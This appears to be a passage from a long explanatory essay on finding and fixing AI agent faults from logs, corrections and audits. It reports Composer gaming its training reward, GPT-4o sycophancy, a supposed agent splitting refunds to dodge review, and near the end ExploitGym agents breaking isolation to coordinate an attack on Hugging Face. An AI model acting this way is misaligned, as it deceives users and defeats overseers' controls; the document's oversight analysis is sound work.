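- Its evaluations didn't show the decline, partly because Claude often recovers from an isolated mistake.
- The evaluations were noisy, so a small drop was hard to tell from chance.
- Privacy controls kept engineers from reading conversations unless a user had submitted them as feedback, so they often couldn't examine the bad answers.
- The company had no clear way to connect complaints with recent changes. When negative reports jumped on 29 August, nobody immediately suspected that day's routing change.

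The company has since developed evaluations that better distinguish working versions from broken ones, and it planned to run them continuously on the live system. It also promised tools for investigating users' reports without weakening privacy. The account is unusually detailed, but the company wrote it, and outsiders can't check the percentages.

### Why grouping by server matters

A fault that affects a few requests badly can almost disappear in an average. Suppose 5% of normal answers are bad and 30% of misrouted ones are. (These rates are invented, since Anthropic published no such figures.)

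| Share misrouted | Bad answers, normal servers | Bad answers, wrong servers | Bad answers overall |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0% | 5% | none | 5% |
| 0.8% | 5% | 30% | 5.2% |
| 16% | 5% | 30% | 9% |

At 0.8% misrouting, the overall rate is 0.992 × 5% + 0.008 × 30% = 5.2%. If the company grades 1,000 random answers a day, the margin of error is about 1.4 percentage points, so a rise from 5% to 5.2% is too small to detect. To detect it reliably, the company would have to grade roughly 190,000 answers from before the change and as many from after it. At 16% misrouting, the overall rate is 9%, which a day's sample would reveal, but the bug would already have been present for three weeks.

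A comparison by server shows 30% against 5% from the start. About 40 graded answers from each kind of server would be enough, but each kind has to be sampled separately because 1,000 random answers would include only about eight from the wrong servers.

This comparison requires a log of which server handled each request and a grade for each sampled answer. A scanner can supply the grades without an engineer reading the conversations, and engineers could find the bad servers from grades and server names alone. The scanner would still have to process private conversations, so users might reasonably want to know about it.

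### Claude Code in 2026

Anthropic had a similar problem the next spring, when users complained for weeks that Claude Code had become worse. In April 2026, *An update on recent Claude Code quality reports* again named three causes, this time in the product around the model. The API was unaffected. The last column of the table lists a field that would have separated affected sessions from the others.

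| Change | In effect | Result | Field to group by |
|---|---|---|---|
| Default reasoning effort lowered from high to medium | 4 March to 7 April | Faster but weaker answers | Effort setting |
| Bug that kept deleting Claude's earlier reasoning | 26 March to 10 April | Forgetfulness and repetition | Whether the session had been idle for over an hour |
| Instruction to write at most 25 words between tool calls | 16 to 20 April | Worse code | Version of the instructions |

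Anthropic made the first change deliberately. Its tests had shown slightly weaker results and much shorter waits, and the company misjudged which mattered more to users. Grouping complaints by effort setting might have shown users' preference sooner, but no scanner could have determined it.

The second was a programming error. When a user returned to a session after more than an hour, the software was supposed to delete old reasoning once, to save time, but it deleted reasoning on every later turn too. Claude carried on without a record of why it had made its earlier choices. The error got past human and automated code reviews and several kinds of tests. Anthropic's staff had trouble reproducing it because an unrelated change to the display hid it in most of their sessions. Finding and confirming the cause took more than a week.

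The third was an instruction, and weeks of internal testing had shown no decline from it. During the investigation, Anthropic removed lines from the instructions one at a time and ran a broader set of evaluations. One showed a 3% drop for both models tested, Opus 4.6 and Opus 4.7, and the company withdrew the instruction.

In both years, the standard evaluations missed the problem, several changes overlapped, and users' reports led engineers to the cause. The problem was also harder to find in 2025 because engineers couldn't see the affected conversations, and in 2026 because many of them were using a different version of the product from their customers. Anthropic has said that more of its staff will now use the exact public version, and that it will test every change to the instructions on each model and release riskier changes gradually.

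Customers can analyse their own logs too. PC Gamer's *AMD's senior director of AI thinks 'Claude has regressed'* quotes the director, who goes by Laurenzo, as saying that the team had "data mined months of logs" and noticed a decline from February. Anthropic's earliest change dates from 4 March, so it can't explain a decline that began earlier. Something else may have caused it, such as the new model that Anthropic released in February or a change in the team's own work. One customer's logs aren't enough to determine which.

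Anthropic also lost goodwill because of the delay. *Anthropic says engineering missteps were behind Claude Code’s monthlong decline* (Nolan, 2026) reports that the company had at first implied that nothing was wrong and that users were largely to blame. Some customers said they had cancelled their subscriptions, and one welcomed the postmortem but doubted that it covered every problem. Anthropic rejected the accusation that it hadn't been open.

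### Grouping the shop's refunds

The shop can apply the same method to its 12 wrong refunds. Each log entry includes the version number of the agent's configuration, and the $340 refund was made under version 31. Suppose 11 of the 12 wrong refunds were made under that version, which handled 400 of the quarter's 2,000 refunds. Its error rate would then be 2.75%, compared with 0.06% for the earlier versions.

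Before blaming version 31, the engineer should check whether it handled the same kinds of orders as earlier versions. The agent can confuse an item's price with the order total only when a customer returns part of an order. If version 31 went live during a sale in which people bought several things at once, it had more chances to make the mistake. The engineer should therefore compare error rates for partial returns only. If there were 200 partial returns under version 31 and 500 before it, the rates are 5.5% and 0.2%, and the sale doesn't explain the difference.

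The engineer should also be careful about trying too many groupings, because comparing refunds by version, hour, country, product and a hundred other fields will turn up some large differences by chance. At the usual 5% threshold, about five of every 100 comparisons will look significant even when nothing is wrong. A suspicious group is therefore only a hypothesis, which the engineer can test with reruns or the next month's refunds.

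The engineer can check what changed in version 31, for example whether the search result began to list the order total before the item's price. The twelfth refund needs a separate look because it went wrong under an earlier version. Going back to version 30 would therefore make the mistake much rarer but might not end it.

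## Improving a system from its logs and corrections

Suppose the engineer finds that version 31 began to list the order total before the item's price, and reruns confirm that this causes the mistake. Going back to version 30 would undo any improvements in version 31, and the approval screen would still hide the item's price. The shop has three other options, from least to most expensive: change the software around the model, add the failed case to its tests, or retrain the model on employees' corrections.

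### Changing the software first

For the refund, the shop can put the item's price first in the search result, show that price on the approval screen, and have the payment service reject any refund above the price of the returned goods. An engineer could probably make these changes within days. The payment rule doesn't depend on the agent or the employee, but it can't catch a refund that is too low.

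The shop can also write the correction down as an instruction. *Learning on the Job* (2026) describes agents that store verified corrections from customer conversations as rules, without changing the model itself. Each of these rules must name a condition that a future agent can observe in the conversation. A rule such as "if the customer returns part of an order, refund only the returned items" is much easier to read and delete than a change to the model's weights, the numbers it learns in training.

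It can be hard to infer a general rule from individual corrections. *ESCROW* (Shu, Dan and colleagues, 2026) describes an agent at the bank BMO that audits the documents in mortgage applications. Experts correct the agent's wrong decisions but don't give the general rule behind the right ones. ESCROW has several copies of a language model each study a different batch of failures. By default, it revises a written procedure only if enough copies propose changing that procedure. Each revision produces a readable list of changes that a compliance officer can approve.

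### Turning failures into regression tests

A regression test reruns a case that once failed, after each change, to check that the fault hasn't come back. The shop's test needs the customer's request, a search result with both prices, and the expected refund of $40. The engineer can replace the customer with an invented one so the shop can keep the test after it deletes the transcript in September.

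The engineer should add similar cases, including one in which the customer returns the whole order and $340 is correct. Otherwise an agent that always picked the smaller number would pass. Each test also has to run several times. If the faulty agent proposes $340 in nine of ten runs, it passes a single run 10% of the time, but three in a row only 0.1% of the time.

An overall pass rate can hide a new fault. Suppose the shop tests 900 ordinary refunds and 100 partial returns. A change raises the pass rate for ordinary refunds from 95% to 97% but lowers it for partial returns from 90% to 80%. The overall rate rises from 94.5% to 95.3%, although the agent now gets twice as many partial returns wrong. ESCROW therefore checks each category c separately:

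PR_c(new) ≥ (1 − ε) × PR_c(start)

Here PR_c is the pass rate and ε is a small tolerance that lets the search build on intermediate versions that do slightly worse in a category. ESCROW compares each revision with the version at the start of the maintenance run. If each revision had to match only the one before it, a 5% tolerance could let the pass rate fall to about 60% of its starting value after ten revisions (0.95^10). The starting point resets with every maintenance run, so the rate could still decline slowly over many runs. To guard against this, ESCROW keeps the cases that earlier runs solved and retests a sample of them each time.

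Some rules need a stricter test than others. *RL-ADA* (2026) proposes that a customer-service agent meet a higher threshold, such as 90%, on fraud detection and identity checks before release. The shop should set its own threshold according to how much harm a failure would do.

### What edits, rejections and approvals teach

Retraining makes sense for faults that are hard to describe in a rule, such as a cold tone in replies to upset customers. The shop's oversight record contains possible training examples.

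| Employee's action | Training signal | Limitation |
|---|---|---|
| Changes $340 to $40 | $40 is a better answer than $340 | The employee may have fixed only part of the answer |
| Rejects $340, then accepts $40 | $40 is preferable to $340 | A rejection alone doesn't give the right amount |
| Approves $340 | $340 is acceptable | The employee may not have checked |
| Stops the agent and takes over | The agent needed help at about this point | The mistake may have come earlier |

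An edit is the most informative of these. *Principled Fine-tuning of LLMs from User-Edits* (Misra, Pacchiano and colleagues, 2026) derives three signals from it. The edited answer is an example to imitate, the pair of answers shows that the user prefers the edited version to the original, and the amount of editing measures how bad the original was.

To learn from the preference, they use a method called direct preference optimisation. Let x be the request, y the model's answer and y′ the edited one. Training adjusts the new model π to increase the average of:

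log σ( β log[π(y′|x) / π₀(y′|x)] − β log[π(y|x) / π₀(y|x)] )

Here π₀ is the original model, σ is a function that converts any number to a number between 0 and 1, and β controls how closely the new model stays to the original. The value rises as the new model gives the edited answer a higher probability, and the replaced answer a lower one, relative to the original model.

Misra and colleagues tested these methods on summaries and emails. A second language model played the user and edited the answers to suit hidden preferences, such as "brief" or "question answering style". The second model applied every preference in some of the training data and only a few at a time in the rest. The table shows how much editing the answers still needed after training, relative to their length.

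| Training | Summaries, full edits | Summaries, partial edits | Emails, full edits | Emails, partial edits |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 0.95 | 0.94 | 0.51 | 0.49 |
| Imitating the edited answers | 0.54 | 0.93 | 0.42 | 0.45 |
| Learning the preference | 1.08 | 0.83 | 0.34 | 0.34 |
| Both | 0.21 | 0.36 | 0.34 | 0.49 |

Imitation barely helped with summaries when the edits were partial, because the model learned to copy answers that were still poor. Combining the methods worked best for summaries but not for emails. Real people may edit less consistently than a model with a list of preferences, so the shop would have to repeat the comparison on its own data.

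Employees at the shop are likely to make partial edits. One might correct the refund amount to $40 but leave the agent's message, "We have refunded your full order." A model that imitated the edited output would learn to issue the right refund with a message that misstates it.

### Learning from interventions

The idea of learning from moments when a person steps in comes from robotics. A simple way to train a self-driving program is to have it copy recordings of an expert driver. But an expert rarely drifts towards the edge of the road, so the recordings contain few examples of how to steer back. After one small mistake, the program is in an unfamiliar situation and is likely to make more.

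Ross, Gordon and Bagnell (2010), in *A Reduction of Imitation Learning and Structured Prediction to No-Regret Online Learning*, explain how bad this can get. If a program errs with probability ε in the situations an expert encounters, it can make up to T²ε mistakes over T steps when it acts alone. With an error rate of 1% and 20 steps, that is up to four mistakes, compared with 0.2 if errors didn't compound. Their solution, DAgger (short for "dataset aggregation"), works as follows:

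1. Train the program on the expert's demonstrations.
2. Let the program act, and record the situations it gets into.
3. Ask the expert what to do in each of those situations.
4. Add the answers to all the earlier data, retrain and repeat.

Under certain assumptions, mistakes then grow in proportion to T instead of T². One is that the expert can recover quickly from the program's mistakes. A refund is hard to get back once the shop has paid it, so corrections made before payment are more useful.

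In its basic form, DAgger asks a driver to steer without feeling the car respond, which makes the driver steer worse. In *HG-DAgger* (Kelly, Sidrane and colleagues, 2018), the human watches, takes over when the car seems unsafe and hands back control afterwards. The software learns only from what the human does while in control. In simulated driving, both methods started from 10,000 recorded actions and added up to 2,000 in each of five rounds. HG-DAgger learned faster and more steadily, as measured by collisions and departures from the road.

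Kelly and colleagues warn that their method is unsuitable where people can't quickly recognise danger and react. The shop's employee couldn't do this because the approval screen didn't show the item's price.

The timing of an intervention is useful even if the person's action isn't. *RLIF* (2023) points out that someone may correctly see that a robot is failing without being able to do the task. But people react late. *Improving Driver Satisfaction with a Driving Function Learning from Implicit Human Feedback* (2026) describes an approach that therefore also counts the moments just before a takeover as bad, and assumes that the person accepted everything else. That assumption is risky for a refund, where the agent's mistake may have happened several steps before the intervention and the employee may never have noticed it.

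An agent can also ask for help. *Physical AI* (2026), a survey, describes robots that do this in unfamiliar situations or when they are likely to fail. Similarly, the shop could send unusual refunds of any size to an employee, instead of only those above $100.

DAgger needs some changes to work for language-model agents. *Student-Centered Distillation Narrows the Agentic Gap Between Small and Large LLMs* (2025) criticizes it for relying completely on the expert and requiring a correction at every step, although it may become clear only later whether a step was right. Even so, *Revisiting DAgger in the Era of LLM-Agents* (2026) reports that a version in which a teacher takes some of the steps improved two small coding agents more than the standard training methods did.

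The best results may come from combining corrections with other evidence. In *π∗0.6*, Amin, Aniceto and colleagues (2025) trained robots on demonstrations, human takeovers, and the robots' own successes and failures. On some of the hardest tasks, this more than doubled the work done per hour and roughly halved the failure rate.

### Evidence from live products

Cursor, a code editor, trained its Tab model on whether programmers accepted its suggested edits. Jackson, Kravtsov and Jain, in *Improving Cursor Tab with online RL*, explain a simplified version of the reward: 0.75 for an accepted suggestion, −0.25 for a rejected one and 0 for making none. If p is the chance of acceptance, a suggestion earns on average:

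0.75p − 0.25(1 − p) = p − 0.25

The model therefore does best if it makes a suggestion only when p is above 25%. The new model made 21% fewer suggestions, and users accepted them at a 28% higher rate. Since 0.79 × 1.28 is about 1.01, the number of accepted suggestions hardly changed, and the main benefit was fewer unwanted interruptions.

Cursor later applied a similar method to Composer, its coding agent, and could release a new version every five hours. *Improving Composer through real-time RL* (Jackson, Trapani and colleagues) reports that the agent's edits stayed in users' code 2.28% more often and dissatisfied replies fell by 3.13%. Retention is a better measure of an edit than acceptance, because people sometimes accept code and then delete it. GitHub's *The road to better completions* likewise reports accepted and retained characters (up 20%) separately from the acceptance rate (up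 12%).

Composer's training also rewarded behavior that didn't improve its work. Cursor had discarded examples with invalid tool calls, so the model learned to make invalid calls on tasks it was likely to fail. It also learned to ask questions instead of attempting risky edits, because it wasn't penalized for code it didn't write. Cursor noticed that the number of edits was falling and changed the reward.

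The shop's $100 threshold could create the same problem. If the agent lost reward whenever an employee rejected a refund, it might learn to split a $340 refund into four $85 payments, which nobody would review.

Airbnb's experience is closest to the shop's. In *Agent-in-the-Loop* (Zhao, Zhang and colleagues, 2025), 40 customer-support employees compared pairs of suggested replies, recorded whether they used one and why, and pointed out missing information. They did this in more than 5,000 real cases, each handling about 11 a day. Retraining on their feedback raised the helpfulness score from 0.658 to 0.713 and the correctness score from 0.851 to 0.882. Employees also used the suggestions 4.5% more often.

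Less than half of the improvement in these two scores came from collecting labels during live work. Retraining on labels collected separately, as Airbnb had done before, already raised them to 0.691 and 0.868. The test cases also came from the live system, which may have favoured the new method. Its clearer advantage is speed, since an update took weeks instead of three months.

### When ratings reward flattery

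In April 2025, OpenAI released an update that made GPT-4o, then a main model in ChatGPT, flatter users, validate their doubts and encourage impulsive actions. OpenAI's *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025) explains that the company had added users' thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings to the training reward. The company's early assessment was that this and other changes had together weakened the main reward signal, which had limited flattery.

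OpenAI's standard tests looked good, and the small group of users who tried the update seemed to like it. Some expert testers said the model's behaviour felt slightly off, but the company had no specific test for flattery and released the update anyway. The release finished on 25 April. By 27 April, the problem was clear and OpenAI changed the model's instructions. The next day it began to restore the previous version, which took about 24 hours.

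The user trial was a poor check on the training because both relied on much the same signal. If people rate flattery highly, a more flattering model will do well in both. OpenAI has since said it will treat such behaviour as a reason to block a release, even when trial results are good.

A customer who was refunded $340 for a $40 item would probably have given the shop's agent five stars. The shop therefore needs a second signal that doesn't depend on pleasing anyone, such as the warehouse's record of returned items. Airbnb's results support this. Training on employees' clearer preferences raised helpfulness from 0.694 to 0.766 but lowered citation accuracy from 0.123 to 0.109. When the company used only preferred replies that employees had also adopted, helpfulness was 0.718 and citation accuracy rose to 0.137.

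### Decisions nobody reviewed

The shop has corrections only for refunds above $100, because employees don't review smaller ones. If the shop retrained the agent on these corrections alone, the agent might improve on large refunds and keep making mistakes on small ones, and the shop couldn't tell this from its records.

Pinterest uses a model to screen posts for low quality. The model sends suspicious posts to human reviewers and passes the rest, so the reviewers would not see the faults it misses. In *PinSieve* (Gao, Wu and colleagues, 2026), people therefore also check a random sample of the passed posts, and the log records each post's chance of being checked. A fault found in a post with a 10% chance counts as 1/0.1 = 10 faults, since there are probably nine more like it among the unchecked posts.

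Suppose the shop does this for refunds that are too low. In one quarter, employees review all 400 refunds above $100 and a random 10% of the other 1,600.

| | Refunds | Reviewed | Faults found | Estimated faults |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Above $100 | 400 | 400 | 4 | 4 |
| $100 or less | 1,600 | 160 | 6 | 60 |
| Total | 2,000 | 560 | 10 | 64 |

The unweighted fault rate is 10/560, or 1.8%, but the corrected rate is 64/2,000, or 3.2%. About 94% of the faults are in refunds that employees would normally never see. The estimate is rough because it relies on only six faults in the sample, and the true number among small refunds could be from about 30 to 130.

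Gao and colleagues also kept the mix of posts used for retraining close to the mix the model would handle. In offline tests on six months of data, a model retrained this way missed 13.3% of low-quality posts, compared with 17.7% for one retrained on a random selection.

A company can avoid the problem by having people review every case. In *Trace2Policy* (2026), human auditors already did this, so the labels required no extra work. But the auditors could see the AI system's answers, which may have influenced their own.

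### Careless approvals

If the shop uses approvals as training examples, the $340 refund becomes an example of a correct refund. Once the accountant finds the mistake, the shop should add a correction that points to the original approval, and exclude that approval from training. It should also exclude every other partial-return approval made on the old screen, since even a careful employee couldn't have checked the amount.

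For other decisions, the shop can weight each employee's judgment by their results on planted faults. The first employee in the earlier example rejected 20 of the 50 faulty proposals and 10 of the 950 correct ones, so they are (20/50) / (10/950) = 38 times as likely to reject a faulty proposal as a correct one. A rejection from them raises the odds of a fault from 1:19 to 2:1. The second employee rejected proposals at random, so the ratio is 1 and their rejections should have no weight.

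Approvals are much weaker evidence. When the first employee approves a proposal, the chance that it is faulty falls only from 5% to about 3%.

Software can remove some bad labels. Airbnb's filter checked for contradictions, such as an employee preferring one reply but sending the other, and for replies that ignored instructions. It removed 34.5% of the examples used to train the model that writes replies. Filtering improved the accuracy of citations but made no significant difference to helpfulness or correctness.

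A model can't always distinguish bad corrections from good but unexpected ones. In *Improve Large Language Model Systems with User Logs*, Wang, Su and colleagues (2026) compare users' feedback with what the model would have predicted. If the two are close, they train on the feedback and keep the updated model only if it outperforms the original in a test. If they are far apart, they train a separate critic to suggest revisions. This is safer than discarding unexpected feedback, which may contain information the model lacks.

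### Held-out tests and staged release

The shop should keep some corrected cases out of training and use them only for testing, because a retrained model may have memorised the cases it was trained on. The test cases should be newer than the training cases, since the model will have to handle future customers. Pinterest tests each retrained model on the following month's data.

More training can also make a model worse. In *Pioneer Agent* (2026), an automated system retrained a small language model to fix its few remaining errors. The new version was worse, so the system went back to the previous one, which was 99.3% accurate.

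Before version 32 pays any refunds, the shop can run it in "shadow", where it receives every request and makes proposals that nobody acts on. Pinterest ran a shadow test for three weeks. Version 31 got 5.5% of partial returns wrong. If version 32 were no better, the chance of 53 correct proposals in a row would be 5% (0.945^53). The shop handles about 54 partial returns a week, so a shadow test takes about a week. A live trial on a random 10% of refunds would take about ten weeks. A short live trial is still worthwhile after the shadow test, because customers may respond differently to the new version.

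### Permission to train on customers' records

Under the GDPR, the shop needs a lawful ground for training on transcripts, even if it is already allowed to store them. That ground could be consent, or a legitimate interest that customers' own interests don't outweigh. If the shop collected the transcripts to investigate faults, it also has to check whether training is compatible with that purpose. Health details are subject to stricter rules.

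If the shop relies on consent, customers must be able to refuse it and still get their refunds, and to withdraw it later. Withdrawal is hard to carry out because the shop can't simply delete one conversation from a trained model. It should record which conversations went into each version, so that it can leave withdrawn ones out of the next. Employees' edits are personal data too, and their consent is often doubtful because they may not feel free to refuse their employer.

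Cursor doesn't discuss consent in either of its two accounts. The shop can avoid most of these questions by fixing the refund fault with software and invented test cases, which require no customer data.

### Recording the repair

A later engineer needs to know what the shop changed, why, and whether it worked. With invented values, the record might look like this:

```
repair_id:         fix-0017
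fault:             agent proposes order total for a partial return
failed_cases:      R-5521 and 10 others under version 31
cause:             order total listed first; confirmed by reruns
change:            version 31 to 32, item price listed first
full_diff:         diff-0032
other_changes:     payment rule 4 and approval screen 7, same week
test_R-5521:       version 31, 1 of 10 correct; version 32, 10 of 10
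other_tests:       no category below version 31
approved_by:       engineer-07, support-manager-02
shadow_test:       2026-04-20 to 2026-04-27
released:          2026-04-28
success_measure:   wrong proposals per partial return (was 5.5%)
roll_back_if:      more than 2 wrong proposals in a week
check_on:          2026-07-31
result:            
```

The success measure counts proposals because the new payment rule blocks overpayments whether or not version 32 works. Counting only payments would make the repair look successful even if the agent still proposed $340 every time. The shop should choose the measure before the release, when nobody yet has a reason to pick one that makes the repair look good.

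Recording the cause of a fault also protects its repair from later changes. In 2025, Anthropic's engineers removed a workaround because they believed they had fixed the underlying fault, but the removal exposed a deeper one. If someone at the shop later wants to rearrange the search result, they can see from the record why the item's price comes first and which test to run.

For a retrained model, the record should also include the starting version, the training examples, the filters, the weight given to each reviewer, and the legal basis for using the data. An engineer can read the change from version 31 to 32 in a minute, but can't read a change to millions of model weights. The shop should therefore keep the old model, to compare the two on new cases and restore the old one if necessary.

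## Giving outsiders evidence they can check

The engineer who repaired the refund agent could open the transcript, rerun the agent and look at the approval screen. Customers, auditors and regulators usually can't do any of this. They depend on what a company gives them, and they need different things.

| Outsider | Question | Useful evidence | Poor substitute |
|---|---|---|---|
| Administrator at a business customer | What did our staff and agents do on our account? | An export of the account's own events | Average figures for all customers |
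| Person affected by a decision | Why did I get this result? | An explanation of that decision and the data behind it | A general description of the model |
| Auditor | Did the company follow its rules in all cases? | A sample that the auditor draws from a full list | Cases that the company picked |
| Regulator | What happened in this case, and who was responsible? | A record from which a stranger can reconstruct the case | A policy document |

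As a business customer, the shop needs such evidence from the company that supplies its model, and it owes such evidence to its own customers and auditor.

Suppose the shop asks customer C-2087 to return the extra $300, and the customer asks what happened. The shop could answer that the agent refunded the $340 order total instead of the $40 price of the returned item, and that an employee approved the amount on a screen that didn't show the price. This answer is easier to follow than the full transcript, and the customer can check both amounts against the receipt. The shop can be confident in it because it recorded what the agent received and confirmed the cause with reruns.

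For more serious decisions, EU law may require an explanation. A mobile phone company refused a woman in Austria a contract of about 10 euros a month after an automated credit check. In February 2025, the EU's Court of Justice held that she was entitled to an understandable explanation of how the check had used her data, and that a complex formula would not be enough. The court suggested telling her how different data would have changed the result, which a company can't do if it has logged only the final score.

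The right covers automated decisions with serious effects, so it probably wouldn't apply to a refund. European data protection authorities still treat a decision as automated if the human check is only a token one. A company that relies on human review may therefore need oversight records showing that the reviewer actually considered the decision.

### Log exports for business customers

Large AI vendors let business customers export records of activity on their own accounts. The table summarises five products, based on the vendors' 2025 documentation. Amazon Bedrock hosts models from several developers.

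| Product | What the activity log contains | Text of prompts and replies |
|---|---|---|
| ChatGPT Enterprise | Conversations, uploaded files and users, through a "Compliance API" | Included |
| OpenAI's API for developers | Sign-ins, new access keys, changed settings | Not included |
| Claude Enterprise | Sign-ins, new chats, changed settings, for up to 180 days | Available separately |
| Microsoft 365 Copilot | Who used Copilot, when, in which program and with which files, for 180 days as standard | Available separately, through a legal search tool |
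| Amazon Bedrock | Who called which model and when, for 90 days by default | Only if the customer switches this on |

An administrator can use any of these logs to check whether a former employee still has access, but finding out what an agent told a customer usually requires a second export. With Bedrock, that text is lost if nobody turned on recording beforehand. The shop calls its model through an API, so the vendor's activity log might show who created the access key but not the $40 or the $340, which the shop has to record itself.

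The exports may omit activity from new agent products. When OpenAI released Atlas, a web browser with a built-in agent, in October 2025, it warned business customers that the Compliance API did not cover activity in the browser. In early 2026, Anthropic warned that activity in Cowork, an agent that works with files on a user's computer, appeared in neither the audit logs nor the data exports. Both companies may have closed these gaps since, but an administrator should check that each new feature is covered before staff start to use it.

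An export can also have gaps that the documentation doesn't mention. In July 2025, security researcher Zack Korman asked Microsoft's Copilot to summarise a file without linking to it. Copilot did, but the audit log didn't list the file. A departing employee could have read confidential documents this way without creating the usual record. Microsoft fixed the fault in August and, by Korman's account, decided not to tell customers that their earlier logs might be incomplete.

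An administrator can look for such gaps by taking a few known actions and checking that each appears in the export. The test should include unusual requests, since Korman's ordinary ones were logged correctly.

The customer never sees some of the facts. During Anthropic's routing bug in 2025, a business customer could have seen from its own records that answers were getting worse, but only Anthropic knew which servers had produced them. The vendor also writes the export, so the customer has to trust that it is intact unless an outside party holds fingerprints of the log.

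### What SOC 2 and ISO/IEC 42001 attest

Vendors often answer questions about their controls by providing a certificate or report, most commonly a SOC 2 report. A SOC 2 report is an accountant's opinion, not a certificate. The accountant judges a service company's controls against criteria from the American Institute of Certified Public Accountants. The criteria cover security, which is compulsory, and availability, processing integrity, confidentiality and privacy, which are optional.

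For a Type 1 report, the accountant assesses whether the controls were suitably designed on a particular date. For a Type 2 report, the accountant also tests whether they worked over a period, usually three to twelve months. Type 2 is much stronger evidence, because a company can write a good approval rule the day before a Type 1 examination.

Processing integrity, the category closest to the refund fault, covers whether a system's processing is complete, accurate and authorised. A company could leave this category out and get a clean report while its agent overpaid customers every week. Even if the shop included it, the accountant would test the controls the shop had described. If the control was "an employee approves every refund above $100", the accountant would find employee-118's approval and record that the control had worked.

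ISO/IEC 42001, published in 2023, is a standard for how an organisation manages AI. To certify a company, an outside body checks that it assigns responsibilities, assesses risks, reviews its own performance and corrects problems. A certificate normally lasts three years, with yearly checks. Under one control in the standard's annex, the organisation decides when its AI systems should record event logs, which they must do at least while in use. A company can exclude a control if it justifies doing so.

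The certificate therefore attests that a company has a working process for managing AI, but not that a particular model gives correct answers, that a log is complete or that reviewers read what they approve.

Both documents still save work. A customer with a recent Type 2 report doesn't have to check whether the vendor removes former employees' access. But the customer should read the scope first. For example, OpenAI's SOC 2 and ISO attestations didn't cover the Atlas browser at its release. A SOC 2 report also lists the tests that failed and often excludes the vendor's own suppliers, which customers can't learn from a logo on a website.

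### Proof drills

*Effective AI Oversight Through Proof Drills*, a March 2026 article in The Regulatory Review by the technology manager Kostakis Bouzoukas, proposes testing companies' records with proof drills. In a drill, a company must produce the complete record of one recent case within a set time, and an independent reviewer must be able to follow it from beginning to end.

The file has four parts. If the shop's auditor asked for refund R-5521 in May 2026, the shop would need:

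1. *What happened:* the customer's message, the agent's proposal, the employee's approval and the payment, all with times.
2. *The system in force:* the model, instructions and settings of version 31, and who approved its release. The shop has run version 32 since 28 April, so a copy of the current settings would be wrong.
3. *What the decision relied on:* the search result with both amounts, and where they came from.
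4. *Who was responsible and what changed afterwards:* the names of the reviewer and the person to whom problems should go, the checks they made, monitoring data for the period, and the record of the repair.

The shop would probably pass in May, but in October it would have trouble with the third part because it deletes refund transcripts after six months. The log would still contain the two amounts, but the shop could no longer show that the search result had listed the order total first. A drill on an older case would reveal this before a regulator asked.

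Bouzoukas suggests starting with 72 hours for some kinds of work and adjusting the period to the risk. A regulator could use drills in routine examinations or after a complaint, without auditing the whole system. A company that misses the deadline has a gap to repair and then repeats the drill, but it hasn't necessarily done anything wrong.

The drill applies only if the AI system's output changed something important, such as the priority of a complaint. Otherwise a company would have to prepare files for every email that was spell-checked. The company may redact sensitive data or show it under controlled access, as long as the reviewer can still trace the evidence.

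The idea comes from emergency exercises in computer security, which often expose weaknesses in written plans. The analogy is reasonable, but Bouzoukas reports no trial of proof drills, so nobody knows how many companies would pass or whether a pass predicts good records elsewhere. A company could also pass by taking six engineers off all other work for three days, so the reviewer should record how many hours of work the file took. The reviewer should also choose the case, since a company would be tempted to pick an easy one.

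### How many cases an auditor should draw

One successful drill is weak evidence about the other cases. If an auditor picks 60 cases at random and every one has a complete record, the auditor can claim with 95% confidence that at most about 5% of all cases have missing or incomplete records.

The calculation is short. If a share m of the records is missing, the chance that n random cases all have records is:

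(1 − m)^n

With m = 5% and n = 60, the chance of a clean sample is 0.95^60, or about 4.6%. A clean sample of 60 would therefore be unlikely if 5% or more of the records were missing. In general, a clean sample of n cases supports the claim that at most roughly 3/n of the records are missing, so the auditor needs a clean sample of about 300 to claim that at most 1% are missing.

One missing record raises the limit for a sample of 60 to nearly 8%. The auditor would need a sample of 93 with only one record missing to bring the limit back to 5%. The auditor should fix the sample size in advance, because someone who keeps drawing cases until the result looks good can get that result by chance.

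The result depends even more on the list the auditor samples from. If the list comes from the shop's log, every case in the sample will have an entry, because a refund missing from the log can't be drawn. The list should come from the bank's ledger or the payment service. The auditor, not the shop, should select the cases at random after receiving the list, so that nobody can tidy up the chosen cases.

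A limit of 5% may also be too weak. The shop made 400 refunds above $100 in the first quarter, so nearly 20 records could be missing even if the sample is clean. If a manager had hidden two of the 400, a random sample of 60 would miss both 72% of the time. Comparing the whole log with the bank's ledger would reveal both. Sampling is more useful for questions that require reading, such as whether the approval screen showed enough information.

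The limit applies to the whole list, not to each part of it. Version 31 handled 400 of the quarter's 2,000 refunds, so a sample of 60 from the whole list would include about 12 from that version. If all 12 are clean, the limit for version 31 is about 22%. An auditor with doubts about version 31 should draw 60 cases from that version alone.

### The OpenAI and Hugging Face investigation

The fullest outside examination of AI logs so far followed the break-in at Hugging Face. In July 2026, OpenAI ran tens of thousands of agents on ExploitGym, a benchmark of computer-security tasks. The agents were supposed to be isolated from one another, but about 1,200 exchanged messages on an improvised message board, and about 700 of those joined an attack on Hugging Face.

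OpenAI allowed three outsiders to investigate: Hjalmar Wijk and Ajeya Cotra of METR, a nonprofit that evaluates advanced AI systems, and Ryan Greenblatt, chief scientist at Redwood Research, an AI safety organisation. Their report, *Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (2026), describes what the agents did and how far readers can trust the evidence.

OpenAI supplied two main sets of data. The first was a copy of about 1.2 million entries from the message board. Many entries were fragments of files, and the investigators pieced them together into more than 70,000 messages and files. The second was about 1,300 transcripts with the agents' written reasoning, many of them millions of tokens long.

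The investigators received this material in stages. At first they had about 285 transcripts, which OpenAI had found by searching for signs of the intrusion. That selection is useful for studying the attack but would exaggerate the share of agents that took part. For the third visit, OpenAI added 1,196 transcripts, chosen by a simple search for any agent that had used the board. The investigators expanded and revised their report substantially after each new set. For example, they learned only on the third visit that "PHASEONE" was the name of an agent, usually one that had assigned work to hundreds of others. They had thought it was a stage of one of the agents' projects.

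The transcripts gave approximate start and end times but no times for individual actions. OpenAI said it couldn't reconstruct the action times with the time and computing power available. The investigators estimated them and warn that the estimates may be slightly wrong. Small errors matter little for a chart of messages per hour but could matter when deciding which of two agents had an idea first. An ordinary timestamp on each action would have avoided the problem.

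### Checking for missing data

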